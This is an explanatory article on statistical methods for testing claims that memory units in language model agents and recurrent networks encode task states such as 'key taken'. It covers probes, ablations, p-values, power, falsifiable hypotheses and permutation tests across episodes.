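# Statistical tests of what memory units in language model agents encode

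## Agents, memory units and statistical tests

A language model agent is a program that works through a task in steps. At each step, it receives an observation, such as the output of a command, and a language model picks an action. The right action at step 40 may depend on something that happened at step 3, so the agent needs a component that carries that information forward, called a memory unit. It may be a note in a text file, a pattern of activations inside the model, or a single cell in a recurrent network. Researchers who study the internals of agents often report that a particular memory unit encodes a particular state of the task, for example that the agent has picked up a key. But networks contain thousands of internal quantities, and some will correlate with having the key by chance, or because they track something else that changes at about the same time. Statistical tests help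 researchers distinguish these quantities from memory units that do encode the state.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program runs any requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. An episode is one complete run on a task.

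Codex sends the whole conversation with every request because it does not rely on the server to store earlier ones. The prompt therefore grows with each request, but the model can process only a limited number of tokens (pieces of words) at once. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The agent can no longer use any detail missing from that list unless it can find it again elsewhere.

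Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, condenses the loop into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, the action $a_t$ depends on the current input $x_t$, on what the agent reads ($\mathcal{R}$) from its memory $M_t$, and on its goals $g_t$; $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, usually the language model itself. In the second, an update $\mathcal{U}$ changes the memory by combining the old memory with the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. Du wrote these equations for memory software, which has separate stages for writing, managing and reading, but they fit a recurrent cell just as well. They also separate two kinds of claim about memory units. The claim that the history of the episode shapes a unit concerns the second equation,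 while the claim that the unit shapes behaviour concerns the first and needs its own evidence.

### Where an agent can keep information

The most visible place for an agent's memory is text, either in the prompt or in an external store from which the agent retrieves entries. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* that an external memory affects behaviour through this retrieval, without changing the model's weights. A memory unit here is an entry, such as "took the key at step 12", that anyone can read, edit or delete.

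The second place is the model's hidden states. At every layer the model represents each token as a vector of activations, and attention layers let later tokens draw on what the model computed for earlier ones. The cache that stores these earlier results grows with the text, as *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) explains. A memory unit at this level is a direction in the space of activations, or a feature, which is a learned direction that is usually active on few inputs and that researchers try to label with a meaning. In a model with attention layers only, everything in the hidden states derives from the prompt, which can make a test of memory misleading. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent that has to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small grid. Before the model began to reason, a classifier could tell from its hidden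 states whether the agent held the key, with 100 percent accuracy on states absent from the classifier's training data. But every prompt stated whether the agent held the key, and no prompt included earlier steps. The classifier had therefore found a representation of the current input, and its accuracy does not show whether the agent could remember a key.

The third place exists only in recurrent models and in hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Jamba, which mix attention with recurrence (*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). A recurrent layer keeps an internal memory of fixed size, called the recurrent state, and updates it as each token arrives. The layer needs no growing cache, but it loses some information about earlier tokens because the state has limited capacity.

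Definitions of agent memory vary. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes token-level memory (discrete entries such as text), latent memory (hidden states) and parametric memory (the weights). It classes techniques that preserve a recurrent state as language model memory rather than agent memory. That boundary makes sense for a survey of memory software but matters less for testing, because whether a component carries "key taken" from one step to a later one is the same question for a sentence and for a recurrent cell.

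A simple gated cell shows how a recurrent unit can hold on to a fact. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) gives the update for a single unit of a gated recurrent unit network, or GRU:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the unit's old activation, $h_t$ is its new one, and the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ is the value the current input would write into the unit. The update gate $z_t$ sets how far the new activation moves from the old one, at $z_t = 0$, to the candidate, at $z_t = 1$. In the full GRU, both the gate and the candidate depend on the current input and on the previous activations of the whole layer. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) presents a reduced version in which both depend only on the current input.

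A cell that stores whether the agent has taken the key would open its gate at the pickup and keep it almost closed afterwards. After fifty steps, about 60 percent of the stored value remains if $z_t$ is 0.01 ($0.99^{50}$), but only about half a percent if $z_t$ is 0.1. If the candidate stays near zero during those steps, the activation fades, so it reflects both whether the pickup happened and how long ago. A researcher plotting that cell could reasonably label it "key taken" or "time since the key".

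### Four claims in the word "encodes"

The sentence "this unit encodes the state S" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the unit *tracks* S, meaning that its average activity differs between steps where S holds and steps where it does not. A stronger claim is that S is *decodable* from the unit, meaning that the activation at a single step is enough to tell whether S holds, even in held-out episodes that were not used to find the unit. A unit can track S even when S is barely decodable from it. Suppose the unit's activity is normally distributed in both conditions, with means 0.2 standard deviations apart. With enough data, a statistical test will reliably detect the difference, but if S holds half the time, the best possible guess from a single step is right only 54 percent of the time.

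Behaviour *uses* the information if the agent would act differently were the unit's content different. This is a causal claim, so passive recording alone cannot settle it. Finally, a claim may be *specific*, meaning that the unit carries S itself and not a correlate. Once the agent has the key, it is also later in the episode, usually in another part of the grid, and more likely to be facing the door. A unit that follows any of these will look like a key unit. The agent might even use such a unit, but for the position of the door.

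Published definitions of "encode" combine these claims in different ways. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, requires that a readout of the hidden state recover the right answer, that it flip when a minimal change to the question flips the answer, and that sham and random readouts stay at chance. These requirements cover the claim that information is decodable and much of the claim that it is specific. They deliberately leave out use, because the paper studies hidden states that contain an answer the model doesn't give in its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) contrasts what a model encodes with what it uses, and reports that in Qwen3 14B, directions that recover a concept reasonably well often have only weak control over the words the model predicts.

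Researchers often use three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether the agent has the key, from a model's activations. An ablation disables a component by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input. A transplant, also known as activation patching, copies an activation from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient) to see whether the recipient then behaves like the donor. Probes test whether a property can be decoded from activations, while ablations and transplants can test whether the model uses it. Probes have weak specificity because, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes, a probe can rely on any correlate of the label.

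*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) gives the clearest short example of tracking and decodability without demonstrated use, although it studies a small puzzle solver rather than a language model agent. The solver is a recurrent network of 27 million parameters that completes Sudoku and mazes by refining two internal states over many steps. Probes could decode properties from those states, such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, and their accuracy rose to about 90 percent by the last step. Ablating the directions that the probes relied on changed performance about as much as ablating random directions. The recurrent state as a whole did matter, since ablating the higher-level state at every step lowered the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3 percent.

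The result counts against those particular directions, but it does not show that the network ignores rule violations. The same information may also be spread over many other directions in the state, and Rodrigues and Kang favour a distributed account. Okcu and colleagues interpret their own null result just as narrowly. Adding an action-related direction to the agent's hidden state produced the intended action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. They conclude only that the edits they tried do not reliably control the action.

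Language model agents can show a similar gap between what they answer and what they do. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) told an agent to archive files without touching locked ones, while background events changed which files were locked. When Qwen3-8B acted without first writing out its reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history had last described as locked and whose lock had not changed since. Yet when asked directly about locks that had not changed, the same model answered nearly perfectly.

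### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a researcher suspects that one cell in a key-and-door agent encodes "key taken". The researcher picks 20 starting positions and runs the agent twice from each, once with the suspected cell disabled and once with a matched control disabled, which is a comparable cell that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Both runs reach the goal in eight pairs, and both fail in two. Only the control run succeeds in nine pairs, and only the run with the suspected cell disabled succeeds in the remaining pair.

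The null hypothesis is the precise statement of "no effect" that the test may reject. Here it states that disabling either cell does the same harm, so when the two runs of a pair differ, each is equally likely to be the one that fails. The test statistic is the number that summarises the data. Here it is nine, the number of the ten uneven pairs in which the run with the suspected cell disabled failed. Under the null hypothesis, those ten pairs behave like ten tosses of a fair coin, and the null distribution gives the probability of each possible result. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, 22 are at least as lopsided as nine to one in either direction. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, which is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. Many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and call the result statistically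 significant.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that the assumption is right. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2 percent chance of being true, or that the agent uses the cell with 98 percent probability. The American Statistical Association made this one of six principles in a 2016 statement, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Statistics organization speaks out on p values* summarises. The probability that the null hypothesis is true depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose only 10 of a network's 1,000 cells matter, and a researcher tests all of them at the 0.05 level and detects 7 of the 10. About 50 cells that do nothing will also pass, making up nearly nine in ten of the "significant" cells. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant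 results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misreading and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

The effect size measures how much the cell matters; the p-value does not. The agent succeeded in 17 of 20 control runs and in 9 of 20 runs without the suspected cell, a difference of 40 percentage points. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 66 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that the cell matters, but only an imprecise estimate of how much.

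Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists. Suppose the cell matters, but less, so that 70 percent of uneven pairs go against it. With ten uneven pairs, this test would reach significance only about 15 percent of the time. With forty, it would do so about 70 percent of the time. Finding no significant effect in a small experiment is therefore only weak evidence that an agent does not use a unit.

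In the file-lock study, for example, Mouseli and Moayedi measured what the agent gains from reasoning before each action, and what it gains from keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt as a text memory. For Qwen3-8B, over 500 episodes per condition, fresh reasoning cut the rate of lock violations by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the old reasoning as well cut it by another 0.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In episodes twice as long, keeping it lowered the rate by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.1, so the result for the shorter episodes did not show that stored text never helps. For those shorter episodes, the paper also gives an upper bound on the benefit of keeping old reasoning, 7.6 percent of the benefit of fresh reasoning, which is more useful than reporting only that the effect was not significant.

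These calculations also depend on counting independent observations correctly. Commands within one episode share a history and tend to go wrong together, so a thousand commands from fifty episodes carry much less information than a thousand from separate episodes. Treating them as independent usually makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore build their confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes. For paired comparisons they use a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the sign of each episode's difference between two conditions and recomputes the average, many times over. If the null hypothesis is true, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative, so the recomputed averages show how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. The coin tosses in the key example follow the same logic, with each pair reduced to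 a win or a loss.

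## From inspecting a memory unit to a hypothesis that can fail

Most claims about what a memory unit encodes begin with a researcher who runs the network, plots the unit's activity over time and notices that it changes when something recognisable happens. Such inspection has found units that nobody had thought to search for. It cannot also test whether the researcher has labelled the unit correctly, because the researcher chose the unit, the episode and the label after seeing the pattern.

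### Cells that follow quotation marks

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code. These networks are not agents, because they choose no actions, but they must carry information forward. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by the activity of single memory cells and found several cells with an obvious interpretation. One cell's activity started high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line break, as a line-length counter would. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. In the source code, some cells tracked comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and another grew more active with deeper indentation.

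The quotation cell was surprising because training passed error signals back through only 100 characters, yet in the published example the cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. They also measured the gates that control how much each cell keeps of its old value, and found that several cells kept nearly all of it almost all the time. This is quantitative evidence of long-lasting memory somewhere in the network.

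The evidence for the labels is weaker, because the paper gives coloured passages but no count of how often the quotation cell was on outside a quotation or off inside one. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that other units in the same work seemed to have no meaning. In their own experiments, a single input word generally changed almost every hidden unit. A cell that is easy to read may therefore hold only a small part of what the network stores about quotations.

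*LSTMVis* (2016) extends the search beyond a single passage. The user marks a stretch of text and sets an activation threshold, which selects the units that are active there. The program then finds similar activity elsewhere in a large data set and lines it up with annotations of the text. This helps to expose cases where the units are active but the hypothesis predicts they should be off. But this search mostly returns places where the units are active, so the user needs a second search, starting from the quotations, to find those during which the units stayed off.

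### One memory dimension, three readings

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays the memory of an agent that plays a version of the video game Doom. The agent sees only what is in front of it. It has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and it dies if it picks up an item too early. Its memory is a recurrent layer of 128 units. The display shows each unit as a row of coloured squares, one for each step. Orange means positive activity, blue means negative activity and grey means a value near zero. Three researchers with experience of such agents each explored the recordings for 35 minutes.

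One of them, Expert #3, sorted the units by how little they changed and noticed one that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. The expert thought it encoded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, however, the unit began grey. The expert replayed both episodes and saw that the first began with the red armour in view and the second with no armour in view. In a third episode, the green armour was visible from the start and the unit was orange throughout. The expert then concluded that the unit encoded whether the agent had seen any armour. But it also stayed orange after the agent had gathered the green armour, with the red one still in view, so the expert added that it encoded having gathered the green armour too.

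The expert was right to open more episodes, and doing so exposed a problem with the first reading. But each time, the expert widened the label to fit the conflicting observation, and no further episode tested the wider label. Taken literally, "has seen any armour" does not fit even the first episode, where the red armour was in view from the start and the unit still changed colour when the green one appeared. It fits only if blue and orange stand for different armours. The last addition is almost impossible to refute in ordinary play. The agent must see the green armour before gathering it, and "has seen it" remains true afterwards, so both versions predict orange once the agent has gathered it. An episode in which the agent sees the green armour but cannot reach it would distinguish them.

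Expert #1 was similarly lenient with two units that turned blue around the time the agent gathered the health pack and stayed blue until the episode ended. The expert called them flags for having gathered it, although both became active four steps before the pickup. Units that track the last stretch of the episode would look much the same. Jaunet and colleagues write that the tool cannot confirm or refute any of these readings, and that they are hints for hypotheses to study by other means, such as statistics.

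### Checking a guess against many samples

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) criticized earlier studies of memory for stopping at guesses based on single cases. They trained small networks with an external memory, again not language model agents, to output a sequence of random binary vectors in reverse order. One network had a memory of 20 cells that it could read and write like a tape. They averaged its reading and writing positions over 500 sequences, guessed its strategy from those averages, and wrote it as pseudocode. In the pseudocode, the network stores each input in the next cell, starting at cell 17 and wrapping around at the end, then steps backwards through the cells to read them out.

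Written as pseudocode, the guess specifies what every cell should contain at every step. To check one cell, Wang and colleagues collected its contents at the same step in all 500 sequences and labelled each with the input that the pseudocode placed there. They then plotted the contents with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. If the guess is right, points with the same label should form clusters, and for several cells they did. The paper also shows a failed guess, where the labels came from the wrong part of the input and were scattered across the plot.

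The failed guess is valuable because it shows that the check can contradict a hypothesis. The random inputs also help, because they make the third vector in a sequence unrelated to elapsed time, so a cell that only counted steps would not produce the clusters. The check is still weak. Wang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye, without calculating how clustered the labels would look by chance, and they used the same 500 sequences to form the guess and to check it. Clear clusters also show only that the content is decodable, and the network might not use it.

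In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test hypotheses on new data, though they study image classifiers, not memory. They guess labels for a neuron from the images that activate it most, then generate new pictures of each label and record how often these activate the neuron strongly. For one neuron, they guessed both "curly dense coat" and "small round whiskers" from the original images. New pictures of the first label strongly activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the second.

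### Severe tests

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that research on the internals of neural networks has relied too heavily on intuition. A vivid picture makes people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers who judge by eye can pick samples that fit their expectations, knowingly or not. They also make many small decisions, such as which observations to exclude and which measures to combine, and each is another chance to get the result they expected.

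Their main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. They recount an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's parameters to random values and found that many methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked convincing because they followed the edges in the image, which people also find important. Leavitt and Morcos are just as wary of labels for single units. One group found a neuron in a recurrent text model that tracked the sentiment of the text, but when another group disabled it, the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before.

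Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by rewriting one several times. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" cannot fail, because nobody can say what "foundation" rules out. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" could fail in principle, but it gives no baseline for how many to expect by chance. A better version predicts that disabling selective neurons will lower accuracy. The best version adds that accuracy should fall on inputs that contain the neuron's feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case disabling such a pattern should do more harm than disabling single neurons.

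Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) express the same concern in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. Researchers should therefore ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is. Many saliency methods were unlikely to do this, since their maps barely changed when the trained network was removed. Severity differs from power, because a test that every hypothesis passes has perfect power but no severity.

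Their practical advice is that the predictions should differ from those for an untrained network and from those of any other plausible mechanism, and that researchers should test their methods on systems whose design they already know. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It examined two ways of explaining transformer models that both looked plausible with standard tools and failed only when the researchers added diagnostic controls.

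Exploration is still useful despite these criticisms. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and Vilas and colleagues recommend exploratory work as a guide to where a mechanism might be. Few people would have thought to list "characters since the last line break" among the things a text model might track, so planned analyses alone would have missed that cell. However, the episodes that suggested a label have already been selected for agreeing with it, so testing the label requires new episodes.

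### Turning a reading into a plan: unit 37

In a hypothetical example, an agent plays a text adventure in which it must find a key and open a locked door. At each step it reads a short description of its surroundings, updates 512 recurrent units and picks a command. Each unit's activity lies between −1 and 1. A researcher watches six episodes and notices that unit 37 stays near 0.1 until the agent takes the key and near 0.9 afterwards.

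Seeing a unit switch on when the agent takes the key is weak evidence on its own, because at least one of 512 units could easily do so for an unrelated reason. The hypothesis that some unit does this would therefore pass too easily. It takes five steps to turn the observation into a hypothesis that can fail.

The researcher first specifies unit 37 of this trained agent, measured after the agent reads an observation and before it picks a command. If unit 212 looks better in the new episodes, that is a new observation and needs its own test. The hypothesis covers only this trained agent, because a second training run may store the same information in different units.

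The second step is to define the state from the environment's log. The game program records what the agent is carrying at every step, so "key taken" is true whenever the log lists the key and false again if the agent drops it. The agent's own statements and the researcher's impression of a replay are poor substitutes because they can be wrong. The Doom simulator logged items in view separately from items gathered, and using those records would have made Expert #3's readings separate hypotheses. The game also must not print the inventory in every observation, or unit 37 could reflect only the current text, as the hidden states did in the grid study by Okcu and colleagues.

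The hypothesis also needs a direction and a size, so the researcher predicts that having the key raises unit 37's activity by at least 0.5. The difference in the first six episodes was 0.8, but it will probably be smaller in new data because the researcher picked this unit for being striking. If the difference is below 0.5, calling the unit a "switch" would be misleading. Without a predicted direction, a fall in activity could also count as a success.

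The fourth step is to list other explanations that fit what the researcher saw. The agent usually finds the key around step 20, so unit 37 may switch on at that time whether or not the agent has the key. After taking the key, the agent spends most of its time near the locked door, so the unit may respond to the word "door" in the current observation. The agent also searches before it has the key and walks afterwards, so the unit may only reflect whether the last command was a movement. For each explanation, the table gives a situation in which only that explanation predicts high activity.

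| Situation | Key taken | Elapsed time | Current observation | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 15, key taken at step 5, no door in the text, last command "look" | high | low | low | low |
| Step 30, no key, no door in the text, last command "look" | low | high | low | low |
| Step 5, no key, door in the text, last command "look" | low | low | high | low |
| Step 5, no key, no door in the text, last command "go north" | low | low | low | high |

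Overlooking the rival explanation based on the current observation has misled researchers. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested the small language model GPT-2 on 300 sentences of the type "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". One feature, which an online catalogue labels "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active when the model failed as when it succeeded. The feature was responding to a word in the prompt. It was almost inactive unless the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, against 19 of the other 255. The appealing explanation that the idea of encryption interfered with the task predicted more correct answers on the 45 sentences once the feature's contribution was removed, but the number fell from three to two. In five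 repetitions of the analysis with different random sentences, the model always had trouble with "the keys", but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure only once.

The last step is to fix the episodes, the test and the threshold for failure. The researcher creates 20 new game layouts and runs the agent twice in each, with the first 14 commands scripted. In both runs, the agent reaches a table that holds a key and a lamp. At step 5 it takes the key in one run and the lamp in the other, and all the other scripted commands are the same. At step 15 the agent is in the same room in both runs, reads the same text and has just issued the same command. The three rival hypotheses listed in the table therefore predict no difference in unit 37's activity, and neither does "has seen the key", since the agent saw it in both runs. For each layout, the measure is the unit's activity in the key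 run minus its activity in the lamp run.

Before the first run, the researcher writes the rule for judging the result in a dated document. The hypothesis passes if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference lies above 0.5, fails if the whole interval lies below 0.5, and remains undecided if the interval includes 0.5. The researcher also uses a sign-flip test to check whether there is any difference at all, because unit 37 might carry a little information about the key without being a switch. If the hypothesis fails, the other three rows of the table can help identify which rival explanation accounts for the result.

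The unit might hold the word "key" from the command rather than the fact that the agent has the key. A third run, in which the agent types "take key" but finds the key chained to the table, would distinguish these possibilities. Scripted commands may also put the agent in situations it would never reach by itself, so the researcher should repeat the measurement in ordinary play. A pass would show that unit 37 tracks the key, but not whether the agent uses that information.

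### What fixed thresholds have caught

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) illustrates why the "undecided" outcome matters. Tu studied a vision-language model that controls a robot arm and retrieves written lessons and images from its past attempts, and tested whether training could move the benefit of this memory into the model's weights. Before training, Tu registered a commitment to withdraw the claim unless the new version succeeded at least 10 percentage points more often than a control version and the difference was significant. The gain was 1 percentage point, which is below the threshold.

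Tu withdrew the claim but did not call it refuted, because the test had too little power to detect the 10-point effect it was meant to detect. With 100 episodes per condition and success rates of around 25 percent, a real gain of 10 points would have reached the required significance only about one time in four or five. Estimating power beforehand would have shown that the experiment needed more episodes.

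Tu also recorded every change of plan in a dated amendment before the step it affected. Under one amendment, Tu would use a paired test if the starting positions matched across conditions and an unpaired test otherwise. The check for matching positions failed for a technical reason, although other evidence suggested that they did match. Tu used the unpaired test, as the rule required, and also reported the paired one.

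A threshold can also be wrong from the start. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asked whether a language model's activations contain information about a path that the model did not choose. One experiment used pairs of worlds with opposite answers and counted a success when a decoder was right about both. Sion first assumed that a decoder with no information would succeed 25 percent of the time, as if its two answers were independent coin tosses. But a decoder with no information that always gives opposite answers within a pair is right about both half the time. Simulations of the null hypothesis exposed the mistake before Sion collected the main data, and Sion replaced the rule with accuracy in single worlds, where chance is 50 percent. Accuracy was 52.1 percent (p = 0.18). Sion concludes that this method did not detect the information, which the model may still contain.

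*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds for a complete description of a small transformer. The network has about 104,000 parameters and no recurrent state. Its inputs are strings of brackets, and its outputs include how deeply the brackets are nested. The first threshold required the described outputs to differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. The second limited differences in the weights. The other two required the predicted effects of altering or disabling components to have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects.

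The description missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann kept the threshold, reported a near-miss and traced most of the error to the network's uncertainty between neighbouring depths. The description passed the other three tests, but it could not have failed them. McCann had built it from the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The original method for predicting the effects of components had done badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five training runs. Its replacement raised the correlations above 0.999, but only because it is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. McCann says that these passes check the software and are not evidence for the description. The first test did have some severity, since the mismatch grew 977-fold when McCann deliberately corrupted the part of the network that reports depth.

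McCann applied the description of one training run to four others. The outputs met their threshold in three of the four cases, but the weights missed theirs by a factor of more than 250, and the correlations for components were only between 0.52 and 0.69. Without thresholds, McCann could easily have called the runs broadly similar. To explain the mismatch, McCann proposed that each run computes the same function in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to the others. Features learned from one run had reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant average would, but after a single fitted rotation they worked almost as well as on their own run. McCann then tested the hypothesis on nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model that had not been used to form it, and the rotation again restored most of the lost accuracy.

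## Testing recorded activity against chance

The scripted comparison of a key run with a lamp run requires control over the game. Researchers often have only recordings of ordinary play, in which the agent takes the key whenever it finds it. Suppose there are 40 such recordings of 50 steps each. They contain unit 37's activity at every step, and the game log records the step when the agent took the key. A test on these recordings can show whether the unit tracks "key taken", which is the weakest of the four claims covered by the word "encodes".

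### Exchanging pick-up times between episodes

For each episode, the researcher takes the unit's mean activity after the pick-up and subtracts its mean activity before. The test statistic is the average of these differences:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{x}_{i}^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{i}^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, and the two means for episode $i$ cover the steps after and before its pick-up time.

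Shuffling the steps within each episode and recomputing $T$ gives a misleading estimate of chance for any unit that changes slowly. For example, a unit's activity might rise by 0.01 at every step, regardless of the key. In a 50-step episode, its mean after the pick-up exceeds its mean before by 0.25, whenever the pick-up happens. Shuffling the steps destroys the rise, so the shuffled differences scatter around zero and the unit wrongly appears to be a highly significant key unit.

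Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, measured how large this error can be. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random increment. They generated pairs of unrelated walks and tested for a relation by shuffling the time steps of one. At the 5 percent level, the test gave a false positive in 94 percent of pairs with 100 steps and in every pair with 500 or 2,000. When they applied it to the increments, which are independent from step to step, the false positive rate was about 5 percent. They also proved that the false positive rate approaches 100 percent at any fixed threshold as the walks get longer, so a stricter threshold does not solve the problem.

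A better method leaves every recording intact and exchanges the pick-up times between episodes, so the activity from episode 1 might be paired with the pick-up time from episode 17. The clock still gives 0.25 after every exchange, as in the real data, so its score no longer looks unusual. Any other drift that depends only on elapsed time also appears in both the real and the exchanged data. By contrast, if unit 37 is a true switch that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after step 20, and the borrowed pick-up time is step 30, ten high steps now count as "before" and the difference falls from 0.8 to about 0.53.

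The researcher repeats the random exchange $B$ times and counts the number of exchanges, $b$, that give a $T$ at least as large as the observed one. Only large values count because the hypothesis predicts a rise. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 999 exchanges reach the observed value, $p$ is 4/1,000, or 0.004.

The added 1 counts the real arrangement, because under the null hypothesis the real pairing of recordings and pick-up times is just one of the arrangements that could have occurred. Without it, a test in which no exchange reached the observed value would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of exchanges can justify. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published permutation p-values are too small by about $1/B$. Zeros are the worst case because they stay zero under any correction that multiplies the p-value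 by the number of tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the sampled arrangements all differ in effect from one another and from the real one. Forty different pick-up times have about $8 \times 10^{47}$ arrangements, so repeats are not a practical concern. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a p-value of 0.001 from 999 exchanges means only that none of them reached the observed value.

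### When the exchange is valid

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, calls the general method session permutation. Its null hypothesis is that the whole history of activity in a session is independent of the whole history of behaviour. It allows each history to be correlated with itself to any degree. The method needs at least five separate sessions, by Harris's count, all under the same conditions. For unit 37, this means that all episodes use the same trained weights, the game draws all layouts in the same way, and the agent carries nothing over between episodes.

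The recordings also need to be equally long. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* cuts every session to the length of the shortest. In the text adventure, if an episode ended when the agent opened the door, its length would depend on when the agent found the key, so it is safer to run every episode for 50 steps.

Harris warns that a third factor can still link the two histories. In the game, that factor might be map size. On a large map, the agent both leaves the first room later and finds the key later, so a unit that responds to leaving the first room will seem to track the pick-up. Exchanging pick-up times only between maps of the same size removes this link.

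A harder problem is that the pick-up time results from the agent's earlier actions, which unit 37 may have influenced, rather than being assigned. A unit that drives the search for the key could be related to the pick-up time without storing anything about the key. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) addresses the same problem in a simulated task where a signal appears only after the subject has refrained from pressing a button for a random interval. Because the signal's timing depends on the subject's own presses, drawing new signal times from scratch would give a false null distribution. The paper's test instead redraws each interval only within the range that fits the recorded presses and rewards. At the 5 percent level, this test gave a positive result in 48 and 45 of 1,000 simulations for two strategies that ignored the signal,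 and in 997 for one that used it.

Their method requires a random event that can be redrawn, and a game can supply one. For example, the game could toss a coin to decide whether the agent's first "take key" command succeeds. Nothing the unit did earlier can affect the toss, so any later difference between episodes where the command succeeds and episodes where it fails must come from the success or its consequences. Harris likewise ranks experiments as most reliable when the researcher randomises one of the two histories.

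The exchange also has little power if the pick-up times are all similar. Suppose unit 37 switches perfectly from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the observed difference is 0.8. If pick-up times are spread evenly between steps 10 and 40, the exchanged differences average about 0.54. If they all fall between steps 18 and 22, the exchanged differences average about 0.76, so the observed difference provides much weaker evidence even though the unit is the same. The researcher should therefore vary how far the key is from the start.

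This weakness became part of a dispute in neuroscience. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing followed the value an animal placed on an action. Both the firing and the values change slowly. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, and a standard analysis classified 42 percent of them as value neurons, where chance would give just under 10 percent. Doubling the length of the experiment did not help. They then reanalysed recordings from the basal ganglia, a group of regions that includes the striatum. The standard analysis found value signals in 32 percent of the neurons, but a stricter test, which used values from other sessions for comparison, cut this to 3.6 percent. The stricter test also detected fewer of the simulated neurons that did represent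 values, 29 percent compared with 42 percent for the standard analysis.

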